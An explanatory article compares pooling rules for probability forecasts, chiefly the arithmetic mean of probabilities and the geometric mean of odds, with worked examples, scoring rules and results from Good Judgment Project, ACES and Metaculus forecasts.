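# Geometric mean of odds or arithmetic mean of probabilities: pooling rules tested on real forecasts

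## What do the two rules do to the same set of forecasts?

Pooling combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. It is used when more than one person or model answers the same question, such as when a weather service runs three storm models and gets three chances of landfall, or a website collects hundreds of amateur forecasts about an election. Statisticians have compared formulas for doing this, called pooling rules, since the 1960s at the latest, and two have received most of the attention. The arithmetic mean of probabilities adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts.

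On many questions the two rules give answers within a percentage point or two of each other, so the choice hardly matters. On questions about rare events, where the forecast tends to matter a great deal, the answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers and forecasting enthusiasts have tried to settle which rule should be the default by scoring both on questions that have since been resolved. Understanding those comparisons requires knowing what each rule does to a list of forecasts and how the scores work.

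### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, 50% to odds of 1, and 10% to odds of 1/9. Odds of o convert back to a probability of o/(1 + o).

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about +2.2 at 90%, so an event and its opposite have the same log odds with the sign reversed. They have no upper or lower limit. Near 50%, log odds change almost in proportion to probability, but close to 0% and 100% they change much faster. Going from 1% down to 0.1%, a move of 0.9 percentage points, changes the log odds by 2.3, about sixty times as much as a move of the same size just below 50%. Nearly every difference between the two pooling rules comes from this faster change near 0% and 100%.

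### The formulas, worked by hand

For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ, with odds o₁ to oₙ:

Arithmetic mean of probabilities = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), turned back into a probability

Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The arithmetic mean is 42.5%. The corresponding odds are 0.111, 0.429, 0.667 and 9. Their product is 0.286, and the fourth root of that is 0.731, which converts to a probability of 0.731/1.731, or 42.2%. Averaging the log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the log odds are −2.20, −0.85, −0.41 and +2.20, and their mean, −0.31, also corresponds to 42.2%.

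The rules agree here because the forecasts are spread fairly evenly around 50%. The log odds of 10% and 90% cancel, which gives 50%, and the two probabilities also average to 50%.

The technical literature mostly calls the arithmetic mean the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds the logarithmic pool. Both extend to questions with more than two possible outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) works through a case in which one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome gives 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. Both rules also have weighted versions, in which some forecasts count more than others. The most common kind on forecasting sites is recency weighting, which gives newer forecasts on a question more weight.

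If one person forecasts exactly 0%, their odds are zero, so the geometric mean gives a pooled probability of zero however many other people disagree. (If someone else forecasts exactly 100%, the geometric mean is undefined.) Researchers avoid this by moving such forecasts slightly inward. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), which pooled the forecasts of 44 highly ranked forecasters on 123 world events, replaced 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of replacement value affects the result. If nine people say 10% and one says 0%, the geometric mean is 6.5% when the zero becomes 0.1%, and 5.2% when it becomes 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is 9% without replacing the zero.

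### The median, and a tempting mistake

The median, the middle forecast when they are sorted, is the usual third candidate. It is the same on the probability and odds scales, apart from a small difference when the number of forecasts is even, and a single extreme forecast cannot move it far. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist whose models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of making landfall in Miami. The arithmetic mean is 35%, the geometric mean of odds about 31%, and the median 25%. In the earlier example of four people, the median is 35%, well below both means.

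Forecasting sites have used both medians and means. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the community prediction, the site's headline number, as a time-weighted median of all forecasters on a question. GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research programme called the Good Judgment Project, draws its consensus line from the most recent 40% of current forecasts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the line showed the median of these forecasts until August 2022 and has shown the mean since.

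A fourth possibility is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, which avoids converting to odds but gives inconsistent results. For forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, it gives 32.2%. The same forecasters' probabilities that the event does not happen are 90%, 70%, 60% and 10%, and their geometric mean is 44.1%. The two results should add up to 100%, but they add up to 76.3%. Dividing each by 0.763 fixes this and gives the event a probability of 42.2%, exactly the result from the geometric mean of odds. The two methods agree for any set of forecasts, because the ratio of the two unscaled results is the geometric mean of the odds. Only the unscaled version is therefore a separate rule, and it gives a lower probability than the geometric mean of odds whenever forecasters disagree. This distinction matters when a comparison lists "geometric mean of probabilities" separately.

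### Four estimates of nuclear war

A real set of nuclear war estimates shows what the two rules do when all the forecasts are close to zero. In a 2019 essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez collected different kinds of estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons had been used in one war in the 74 years since their invention, which gives about 1.4% a year. The median answer in a 2005 survey of proliferation experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.21% a year. A 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks implied a 0.39% annual chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. Professional forecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc. put the chance of a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021 at 1%, or about 0.40% a year.

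Rodriguez took the simple average, 1.10%, and said in a footnote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better if there had been time. The geometric mean of odds for the same numbers is 0.84%, and the median is 0.90%.

How much this difference matters depends on how the number is used. It is about a quarter of a percentage point, which few people would notice, but the higher estimate is 1.3 times the lower one. If the annual chance stayed constant and each year were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 67% at 1.10% a year and 57% at 0.84%. Neither assumption is realistic, but small annual differences accumulate over time.

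### When the gap grows

When every forecast is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives a lower probability than the arithmetic mean, unless the forecasts are identical, in which case the two rules agree. When every forecast is above 50%, it gives a higher one. In both cases the geometric mean is further from 50%. This is usually also true when forecasts fall on both sides of 50%, though the difference is smaller. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an arithmetic mean of 55% and a geometric mean of 57%. An exception is when ten people say 60% and one says 1%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 54.6% and a geometric mean of 48.8%. The 1% forecast pulls the geometric mean below 50%, but it is still closer to 50% than the arithmetic mean is.

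How far apart the rules lie depends on how far apart the forecasters are. For small probabilities a simple formula covers it. Odds and probabilities are nearly the same thing when both are small, so the geometric mean of odds is close to the plain geometric mean. Suppose the natural logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s (the forecasts are then "log-normal"). Their geometric mean is exp(m). Their arithmetic mean is exp(m + s²/2), a standard property of that distribution. Dividing one by the other gives

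arithmetic mean / geometric mean ≈ exp(s²/2)

The relative gap between the two pooled forecasts depends only on the spread of the individual forecasts. Because the spread is squared inside an exponential, the gap grows slowly at first and then very fast as the spread increases. In the table, "within a factor of 3" means that about two-thirds of forecasts lie between a third of the middle forecast and three times it. The last column gives the share of forecasters, counted from the highest forecast down, whose forecasts together make up half of the arithmetic mean.

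| Two-thirds of forecasts lie within | s | Arithmetic mean / geometric mean | Half of the arithmetic mean comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 0.69 | 1.3 | the top 24% |
| a factor of 3 | 1.10 | 1.8 | the top 14% |
| a factor of 5 | 1.61 | 3.7 | the top 5% |
| a factor of 10 | 2.30 | 14 | the top 1% |

The formula works fairly well even on four numbers. The nuclear estimates have s of about 0.76, so the formula predicts a ratio of 1.34, and the actual ratio is 1.32. The same essay from Rethink Priorities cites an example with a wider spread, a study of accidental war between the United States and Russia whose 90% interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 7%. A reader who entered that interval into Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, reported a median of about 0.4% and a mean of about 1.7%. The median of a log-normal distribution equals its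 geometric mean, so the ratio is a little over 4, while the formula predicts just under 5. The same arithmetic applies even though this spread is within one model rather than between people.

The bottom row of the table needs two cautions. First, its log-normal distribution is so wide that, unless the median is tiny, it puts some weight on probabilities above 100%. With a median forecast of 0.1% and a bell curve in log odds, which stays below 100%, the ratio is about 10, and it reaches 14 only for much rarer events. Second, if half of the arithmetic mean comes from one forecaster in a hundred, about 90% of ten-person panels will include no such forecaster, and their arithmetic mean will usually be well below 14 times the geometric mean. In the other 10% it may be far higher. When a small group's forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, their arithmetic mean is therefore unstable and can depend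 largely on who happened to be in the group.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to how low a very low forecast is. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which the geometric mean (also called the logarithmic pool) combines into about 3%. The arithmetic mean is about 25%. If the low forecast is 0.01% instead, the geometric mean drops to about 1%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 25%. Someone who thinks the low forecaster knows something will want this sensitivity, but someone who suspects the extra zero was careless will not.

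A forecast of 50% also affects the two rules differently. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI systems, averages several runs of a system on each question and enters 50% for any run that fails. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the arithmetic mean drops by about 9 percentage points, to 86%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 91%, a drop of about 4 points. The paper prefers averaging log odds partly for this reason, but says the preference is empirical and has no formal guarantee.

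The two rules differ much less when all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%. The gap is then usually under 3 percentage points and never more than about 7. A gap near 7 points requires a lopsided group, such as five people at 10% and three at 73%, for whom the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 34% and the geometric mean of odds gives 27%. A test will need a great many questions of this kind to tell the rules apart.

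### How to score a forecast

Comparing the rules on real questions requires scoring each probability against what happened. The two common measures are the Brier score and the log score. In the form used here, lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

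Brier scores are reported on two scales, 0–1 and 0–2. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so "rain" and "no rain" both count and the worst possible score is 2. GJ Open still does it this way and gives a 70% forecast that comes true a score of 0.18. On yes/no questions the 0–2 score is always double the 0–1 score, so converting is easy, but a reader who compares numbers from two studies has to check which scale each used. Some authors halve Brier's sum, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does for football matches, which puts yes/no questions back on the 0–1 scale.

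The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, again averaged over questions. The 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.69. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the questions are independent, a forecaster's total log score depends only on the probability he or she in effect gave to the whole sequence of outcomes that occurred.

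The Brier score and the log score are both "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. They treat forecasts near 0% or 100% differently. If one forecaster says 99%, another says 99.9%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. If the event does happen, the second forecaster's log score is better by less than 0.01. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong has an infinite log score, which no later success can make up for. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. It also reverses the sign of the log score, so that higher is better.

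A score reflects several qualities of a forecast, including calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events given a 30% chance, about 30% should happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or higher, it rained half the time, so the forecaster was badly calibrated at high probabilities and, as Brier noted, needed to adjust his scale. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In another sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the 0–2 scale. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones, scored better, at 0.19.

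Forecasts are underconfident when the stated probabilities lie too close to 50%. For example, events given 70% might happen 80% of the time, and events given 30% might happen 20% of the time. A crowd's pooled forecasts can be underconfident even when its members' forecasts are not, and moving the pooled forecasts moderately away from 50% will then improve their scores. Forecasters sometimes do this on purpose by multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor above 1, which is called extremizing. The geometric mean of odds usually gives a more extreme probability than the arithmetic mean even without extremizing, so it has an advantage when the two rules are compared on an underconfident crowd.

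## Which rule scored better on the Good Judgment forecasts?

On the Good Judgment forecasts, rules that average log odds, or something close to them, have scored better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from the averaging itself, because the most successful rules also extremized, discounted old forecasts or gave good forecasters more weight. The most detailed test of that question used forecasts from a different project.

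### Where the forecasts came from

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. The programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was a series of tournaments on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own platform and ran its own tournament, but all five used the same questions.

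The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's forecasting tournament every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) counts over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. IARPA averaged Brier scores over individuals, days and questions, so a team scored better by being right early as well as at the end. The paper gives the two-sided Brier formula, which runs from 0 to 2, but its worked example uses the 0–1 scale. A 60% forecast that comes true scores 0.32 by the formula, but the paper prints 0.16.

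According to AI Impacts, a research organisation, IARPA's questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and IARPA chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The two pooling rules give similar answers in that range, but some volunteers gave forecasts well outside it. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) covers the project's first two years, with over 2,300 forecasters and 166 yes/no questions, and every question received at least one forecast of exactly 0% and at least one of exactly 100%. Anyone using the geometric mean of odds on these data must therefore first move those forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

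The volunteers in that sample held at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They earned $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, regardless of accuracy, and the top 20 appeared on a leaderboard. Most made only one or two forecasts per question, although questions stayed open for about a hundred days. A pool of everyone's latest forecasts on any given day therefore contains many that are weeks old, and an analyst has to decide how to handle them before averaging.

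GJ Open, the public site that followed the project, has its own questions and its own forecasters, who choose what to answer and aren't sorted into the project's experimental groups. Results from the tournaments may not carry over to it, and no published test appears to compare the two pooling rules on GJ Open forecasts. The site's switch from a median to a mean in 2022 therefore doesn't show which rule scores better there. The tournament forecasts are free to download, so anyone can rerun the comparisons on those.

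### The project's own rule

The Good Judgment Project tried many pooling rules, and Mellers and colleagues say that a fairly simple one outperformed the others in all four years. They describe it as a geometric mean of the log odds, which must mean the geometric mean of odds, since log odds can be negative. The project then raised the result to a power:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of the odds)^a

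Raising odds to the power a multiplies the log odds by a. When a is above 1, the formula extremizes the pooled forecast, moving it away from 50%. When a is below 1, it moves the forecast towards 50%, and when a is 1, the result is the geometric mean of odds. The project estimated a from data, discounted older forecasts, and gave more weight to people who had a good record or put in more effort.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived the one-parameter formula from a simple model of how experts estimate probabilities. They tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found it superior to several widely used rules. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online summary of the paper, lists four of these rules: the arithmetic mean, the median, the logarithmic pool, and the beta-transformed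 linear pool, which corrects the arithmetic mean with a flexible curve. The new formula had a better Brier score than all four.

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds, which is the formula above with a = 1. The result is therefore good evidence that an extremized geometric mean beat both the arithmetic mean and the unextremized geometric mean on these 69 questions. It does not show which of those two scored better.

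*Aggregating forecasts* puts the value of the extremizing factor a that minimises the Brier score between 1.161 and 3.921. If the geometric mean of odds comes to 70%, a factor of 1.161 raises it to 73% and a factor of 3.921 raises it to 96.5%. Raising a forecast improves the average Brier score only if the event happens more often than the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. The smaller factor therefore helps if events pooled at 70% happen more than about 71% of the time. The larger one helps only if they happen more than 83% of the time, which would mean the crowd was very underconfident. The whole range lies above 1, so extremizing helped, but 69 questions evidently provide little information about how far to extremize.

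The same summary describes the factor as "fitted to the data at hand". Fitting the factor to the questions used to score it gives it an unfair advantage over rules with nothing to fit. A factor of 1 gives the plain geometric mean of odds, so the fitted rule cannot score worse than that mean on those questions. Satopää and colleagues point out that a formula with one parameter is robust against overfitting, and with 69 questions the advantage is probably small. Still, the margin on new questions would be more useful, and later work on the tournament data did use different questions for fitting and scoring.

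The largest gains reported for the project's rule are the least informative about pooling. Mellers and colleagues report that the rule outperformed the simple mean of forecasts in a control condition by as much as 60%. According to AI Impacts, the project beat IARPA's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. But the project also trained its forecasters, put them in teams, and grouped the best 2% of each year, whom it called superforecasters, to work together the next year, so comparisons with a control group don't isolate the effect of the formula.

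*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) reports early results in which a simple average of the better forecasters scored roughly 0.34 on the 0–2 scale and teams scored roughly 0.26. Teams scored about 0.23 when their forecasts were also weighted and pushed away from 50%, with older forecasts discounted. If these approximate scores are right, the three changes together improved the teams' score by about 12%, much less than the gap between teams and people working alone. Ungar and colleagues found that, of the changes they tried, pushing forecasts away from 50% helped most.

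### Probabilities or log odds, before or after recalibrating

The most detailed published test of which scale to average on used forecasts from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), a project separate from Good Judgment that IARPA funded under another contract. ACES had its own volunteers, who forecast on similar topics, such as the Taiwanese presidential election and Greek debt. The researchers kept 176 resolved yes/no questions of the form "will X happen by date Y?", on which 1,401 people had given probabilities. They replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%.

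They wanted to know whether to average probabilities or log odds, and whether to correct systematic errors before averaging or after. The correction, which they call recalibration, is a straight line in log odds:

recalibrated log odds = γ × (log odds) + τ

The slope γ has the same effect as the extremizing factor a. The shift τ moves all forecasts in the same direction, which extremizing cannot do. To avoid scoring the rules on the questions used to fit γ and τ, the researchers fitted them on 90% of the questions, scored the remaining 10%, and repeated this until every question had been scored. The scores below are on the 0–1 scale. The simple average's score is calculated from the percentages.

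| Rule | Brier score | Better than the simple average by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of probabilities | about 0.153 | – |
| Average probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

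Recalibrating the forecasts and then averaging their log odds beat the simple average overall and on 86% of the individual questions. Fitting a separate correction for each person improved the average score slightly more, but only because of large gains on a few questions. The simpler rule, without individual corrections, did better on 131 of the 176 questions, and the researchers recommended it.

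The 26.7% improvement includes the effect of recalibration, so it does not measure the geometric mean's margin over the arithmetic mean. For the log odds rule, the fitted γ was about 1.16, which extremizes forecasts mildly, and τ was about −0.70, which roughly halves the odds. Together they turn a forecast of 20% into 9%, 50% into 33%, and 80% into 71%. The 80% forecast moves towards 50%, the opposite of extremizing. Most of the events in the set did not happen, and the volunteers had given them too much probability. A large part of the improvement therefore came from correcting this crowd's overestimates on this kind of question. A different set of questions might need a different shift, or none.

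The third and fourth rows give the closest comparison of the two averaging scales. Both rules first recalibrate each forecast, then one averages probabilities and the other averages log odds. Averaging log odds scored 9% better, at 0.112 against 0.123. The scale is not the only difference between the rules, though, because the researchers fitted γ and τ separately for each one and got quite different values. They did not score the plain geometric mean of odds, which averages log odds without any correction.

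The order of recalibrating and averaging affects the result only when probabilities are averaged. If the same linear function is applied to everyone's log odds, the average of the corrected values equals the corrected average. The winning rule can therefore be written as the geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 1.16 and then halved. This is the Good Judgment Project's formula with the halving added.

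### Plain averages on the four-year data

The best source for comparing averages without any correction is *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022). They used all four years of Good Judgment data and kept the yes/no questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days. They adjusted the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and assumed that people still believed any forecast they had not updated.

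Satopää and colleagues averaged probits rather than log odds. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left: 0 for 50%, −1.28 for 10% and −2.33 for 1%. Like log odds, probits stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, but less. Forecasts of 30% and 80% pool to 55% as probabilities, 56% through probits and 57% through log odds. Forecasts of 1% and 50% pool to 25.5% as probabilities, 12% through probits and 9% through log odds. The probit average thus falls between the other two averages and closer to the geometric mean of odds, so the results are decent indirect evidence about the geometric mean. They are weak evidence about the extremes, because Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

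They measured how much each rule improved on a typical individual's Brier score and split the improvement into parts. Pooling can cancel random error, which they call noise. It can also change bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, and it can gain or lose information about the outcome. For untrained volunteers working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, the arithmetic mean improved the expected score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. The net gain was about 0.05 on the 0–1 scale.

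The probit average avoided most of that loss. It reduced noise and left bias and information at roughly the individual forecasters' levels, and Satopää and colleagues rate it the best of the averaging rules. If it cancels about as much noise as the arithmetic mean does, changing the scale gained up to 0.02 for this group, a real improvement next to a net gain of 0.05. The researchers also drew random crowds of 5 to 75 forecasters, and the arithmetic mean's bias towards 50% persisted even in the largest.

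Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, called trimming, can remove much of the arithmetic mean's disadvantage. Using the median also helps. But Satopää and colleagues see no principled way to decide, before the outcomes are known, how much to trim, and they suggest using the probit average as it is.

The probit average's advantage over the arithmetic mean depended heavily on who was forecasting. For superforecasters, the differences between the rules were small and not statistically significant. The advantage was largest when crowd members had not talked to one another. Both results fit the formulas, since people who share information tend to give similar forecasts, and the two rules give different results only when forecasts are spread out.

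In the same study, Satopää and colleagues tested recalibration out of sample. For each question, they fitted a slope and a shift for the probit average on all the other questions, then used them to forecast that question. They also tried dropping older forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record or frequent updates, testing the three adjustments separately and in every combination. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination that included it. When all three were combined, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the other two both helped reduce noise.

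Recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts on questions that were still far from resolving. Satopää and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the effect was especially strong for untrained teams, which had the least data.

### Extremizing without a track record

Fitting a slope requires a stock of resolved questions, preferably from the same crowd, so no one can fit one from thirty forecasts of a single event with no history. Ville Satopää designed the regularized Bayesian aggregator for this case in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*. According to Satopää and colleagues, that paper tested the rule on Good Judgment data against others that need no track record, including the arithmetic mean, the median and the probit average. They then included it in their own comparison on the four-year data.

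The rule uses the forecasts themselves to estimate how far to extremize. Forecasters may disagree because of random error or because they know different things. If the disagreement is all error, the forecasts should be averaged. If each person holds a different piece of real evidence, the pooled forecast should often be more extreme than the average, since nobody has counted all the evidence. One set of forecasts cannot settle which explanation is true, but very wide disagreement is possible only if some of it is error, which sets a minimum amount of error. The rule weights every possible division between error and evidence by how well it fits the forecasts, then combines the results.

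The aggregator also needs a starting probability that the forecasters would have shared before learning anything specific to the question. The Good Judgment Project did not routinely collect one, so Satopää and colleagues used 50%. With that starting probability, the aggregator usually moves the probit average further from 50%, and moves it more when the crowd is larger because, under its model, a larger crowd holds more evidence in total. Using the average forecast from a question's third day instead gave very similar results.

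For volunteers working alone, the aggregator scored best of the formulas that need no track record, and the probit average scored better than the arithmetic mean. With only five forecasts the aggregator matched the probit average, and with more it scored better. About half its improvement over individual forecasters came from cancelling noise, and the rest from lower bias and better use of information. The aggregator also usually gave the most extreme forecasts, and a rule could do well in this comparison partly by giving forecasts further from 50%.

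The aggregator lost its advantage when forecasters had worked together. It did worse than the probit average for crowds drawn almost entirely from one team, because it always treats some disagreement as the result of separate evidence, and team members have already shared theirs. For superforecasters it had no significant advantage.

In the second year the project also ran two prediction markets, in which participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as the probability. In comparisons with volunteers who had the same level of training as the traders, the markets improved on individual forecasts by more than any of the averages or the regularized aggregator did. Most of their extra advantage was in information, which is hard to recover by applying a formula to a list of final probabilities. The data for this comparison cover only one year and are noisier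 than the rest.

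## Which rule scored better on Metaculus?

In 2021 a forecaster scored the geometric mean of odds, the median and the arithmetic mean of probabilities on 847 resolved yes/no Metaculus questions, compared with the 69 questions used to test the Good Judgment Project's formula. None of the pooled forecasts were recalibrated. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean by about 5% and the median by slightly less. The treatment of old forecasts made about twice as much difference as the choice of rule, and on the most recent questions the median scored nearly as well as the geometric mean.

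### How Metaculus pools forecasts

On yes/no questions, Metaculus displays a Community Prediction, which is a recency-weighted median. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the Community Prediction is the value with half of the total weight on either side.

On a question with 78 forecasters, the newest 11 forecasts hold about half of the weight and the oldest 39 hold about 5%. The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts, so the newest gets the most weight even if it is months old. The formula is meant to make the Community Prediction respond to real changes of opinion without jumping at every new forecast. It takes roughly √N of N forecasters, or about nine of 78, to move the prediction substantially.

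Withdrawals also affect the pool. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction drops to 50%. Either mean would drop from about 53% to 50%. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime (about five weeks for a year-long question), unless the forecaster updates it, reaffirms it or has chosen a different limit. Automatic withdrawal removes some of the stale forecasts that recency weighting was designed to discount.

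Metaculus leaves bots out of the pool by default. It also hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that, forecasters can see the prediction unless they choose to hide it, and some probably move towards it. That would bring the forecasts closer together and make the choice of pooling rule matter less.

For years Metaculus also ran a more complicated pool, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with a good record and pushed the result away from 50%. It was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Metaculus (2022) asked forecasters how much better the Metaculus Prediction would be over the following year. The latest estimate, from 17 forecasters, is 1.04, which presumably means about 4%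 better. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only in a tool for exploring different pools.

A Metaculus employee ranked users by their record before each question opened, then computed the recency-weighted median for only the top 5, 10 or up to 30 of them. No top group clearly beat the full crowd. The top five did worse than everyone else combined, though the top 30 did better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Dropping the lowest-ranked users made the median slightly worse. This may be partly because new users start with a low reputation, so the users dropped may have been mostly newcomers. All of these pools used the median, so the results might differ for the geometric mean of odds.

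### The 2021 test

For each question, the script downloaded the final distribution of forecasts, which records how much weight the crowd put on each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Metaculus supplied this distribution both with and without extra weight on recent forecasts. The script applied each pooling rule to both versions and scored the results against the outcomes. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters, and about four-fifths had between 34 and 188.

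| Rule | Brier score, recency-weighted | Log score, recency-weighted | Brier score, unweighted | Log score, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, unscaled | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |

In all four columns, the geometric mean of odds scored better than the median, which scored better than the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds had a weighted log score 0.022 lower than the arithmetic mean's, which means it typically gave about 2% more probability to what actually happened (52% instead of 51%, for instance). That is a small gain on any one question, but it requires no extra forecasts.

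The Metaculus Prediction scored better than all of these, at 0.110 and 0.359, but the comparison is unreliable because the script had its forecasts for only 722 of the 847 questions. If the geometric mean of odds scored about 0.15 on the 125 missing questions, it would match the Metaculus Prediction's 0.110 on the other 722. A score of 0.15 would not be unusual if the missing questions were somewhat harder. The forecaster who ran the test also noted that the Metaculus Prediction had been underperforming on more recent questions.

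The script also scored a strongly extremized version of the geometric mean of odds, which did about as well as the plain version on the Brier score but worse on the log score.

### Weighting by recency

Recency weighting improved the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, depending on the rule. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved it by 0.006 with weighting and 0.008 without. The worst rule in the table with weighting scored 0.122, which was better than the 0.128 of the best rule without it. These results suggest that finding out when each forecast was made should take priority over finding a better formula.

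The script scored only each question's final distribution, which probably exaggerates the benefit of discounting old forecasts. By then, the pool contains many forecasts that people made before important news and never updated. Early on, it contains few.

Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, scored pools on 650 Metaculus questions at an early, a middle and a late point in each question's life. On average, the questions were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. The data did not identify the forecasters, so someone who updated five times counted five times. They compared the median and the arithmetic mean under four ways of weighting forecasts, but did not include the geometric mean of odds. The scores below are Brier scores, with the sign changed so that lower is better.

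| Weighting of forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |

Recency weighting with exponential decay scored worse than equal weighting, possibly because the decay was so steep. Each forecast got 90% of the weight of the next newer one, so the newest seven held about half of the weight even on questions with hundreds of forecasts. With 893 people in the pool, Metaculus' formula would spread half of the weight over about the newest 40. A pool that depends on seven forecasts loses much of the benefit of having a crowd. However, Hassoun and colleagues report that this rate of decay was close to the best one for exponential weighting. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because a very slow decay is almost the same as equal weighting, which scored better.

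Kairosis, their own method, discounts old forecasts more heavily when opinion seems to have shifted. It sorts forecasts into five bands of 20 percentage points. For each moment in the question's history, it then calculates the probability that the forecasts before and after came from different distributions, starting from the assumption that opinion shifts about once every ten forecasts. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the most recent shift. The weights stay close to exponential decay if nothing has changed, but after a sudden and obvious change, earlier forecasts get almost no weight.

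On a question about whether Trump would still be president in 2019, for example, the method found a probable shift in August 2017, around the time his campaign handed documents to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It then gave much less weight to earlier forecasts. The kairosis-weighted median was the only method that beat the unweighted median on every measure the researchers used.

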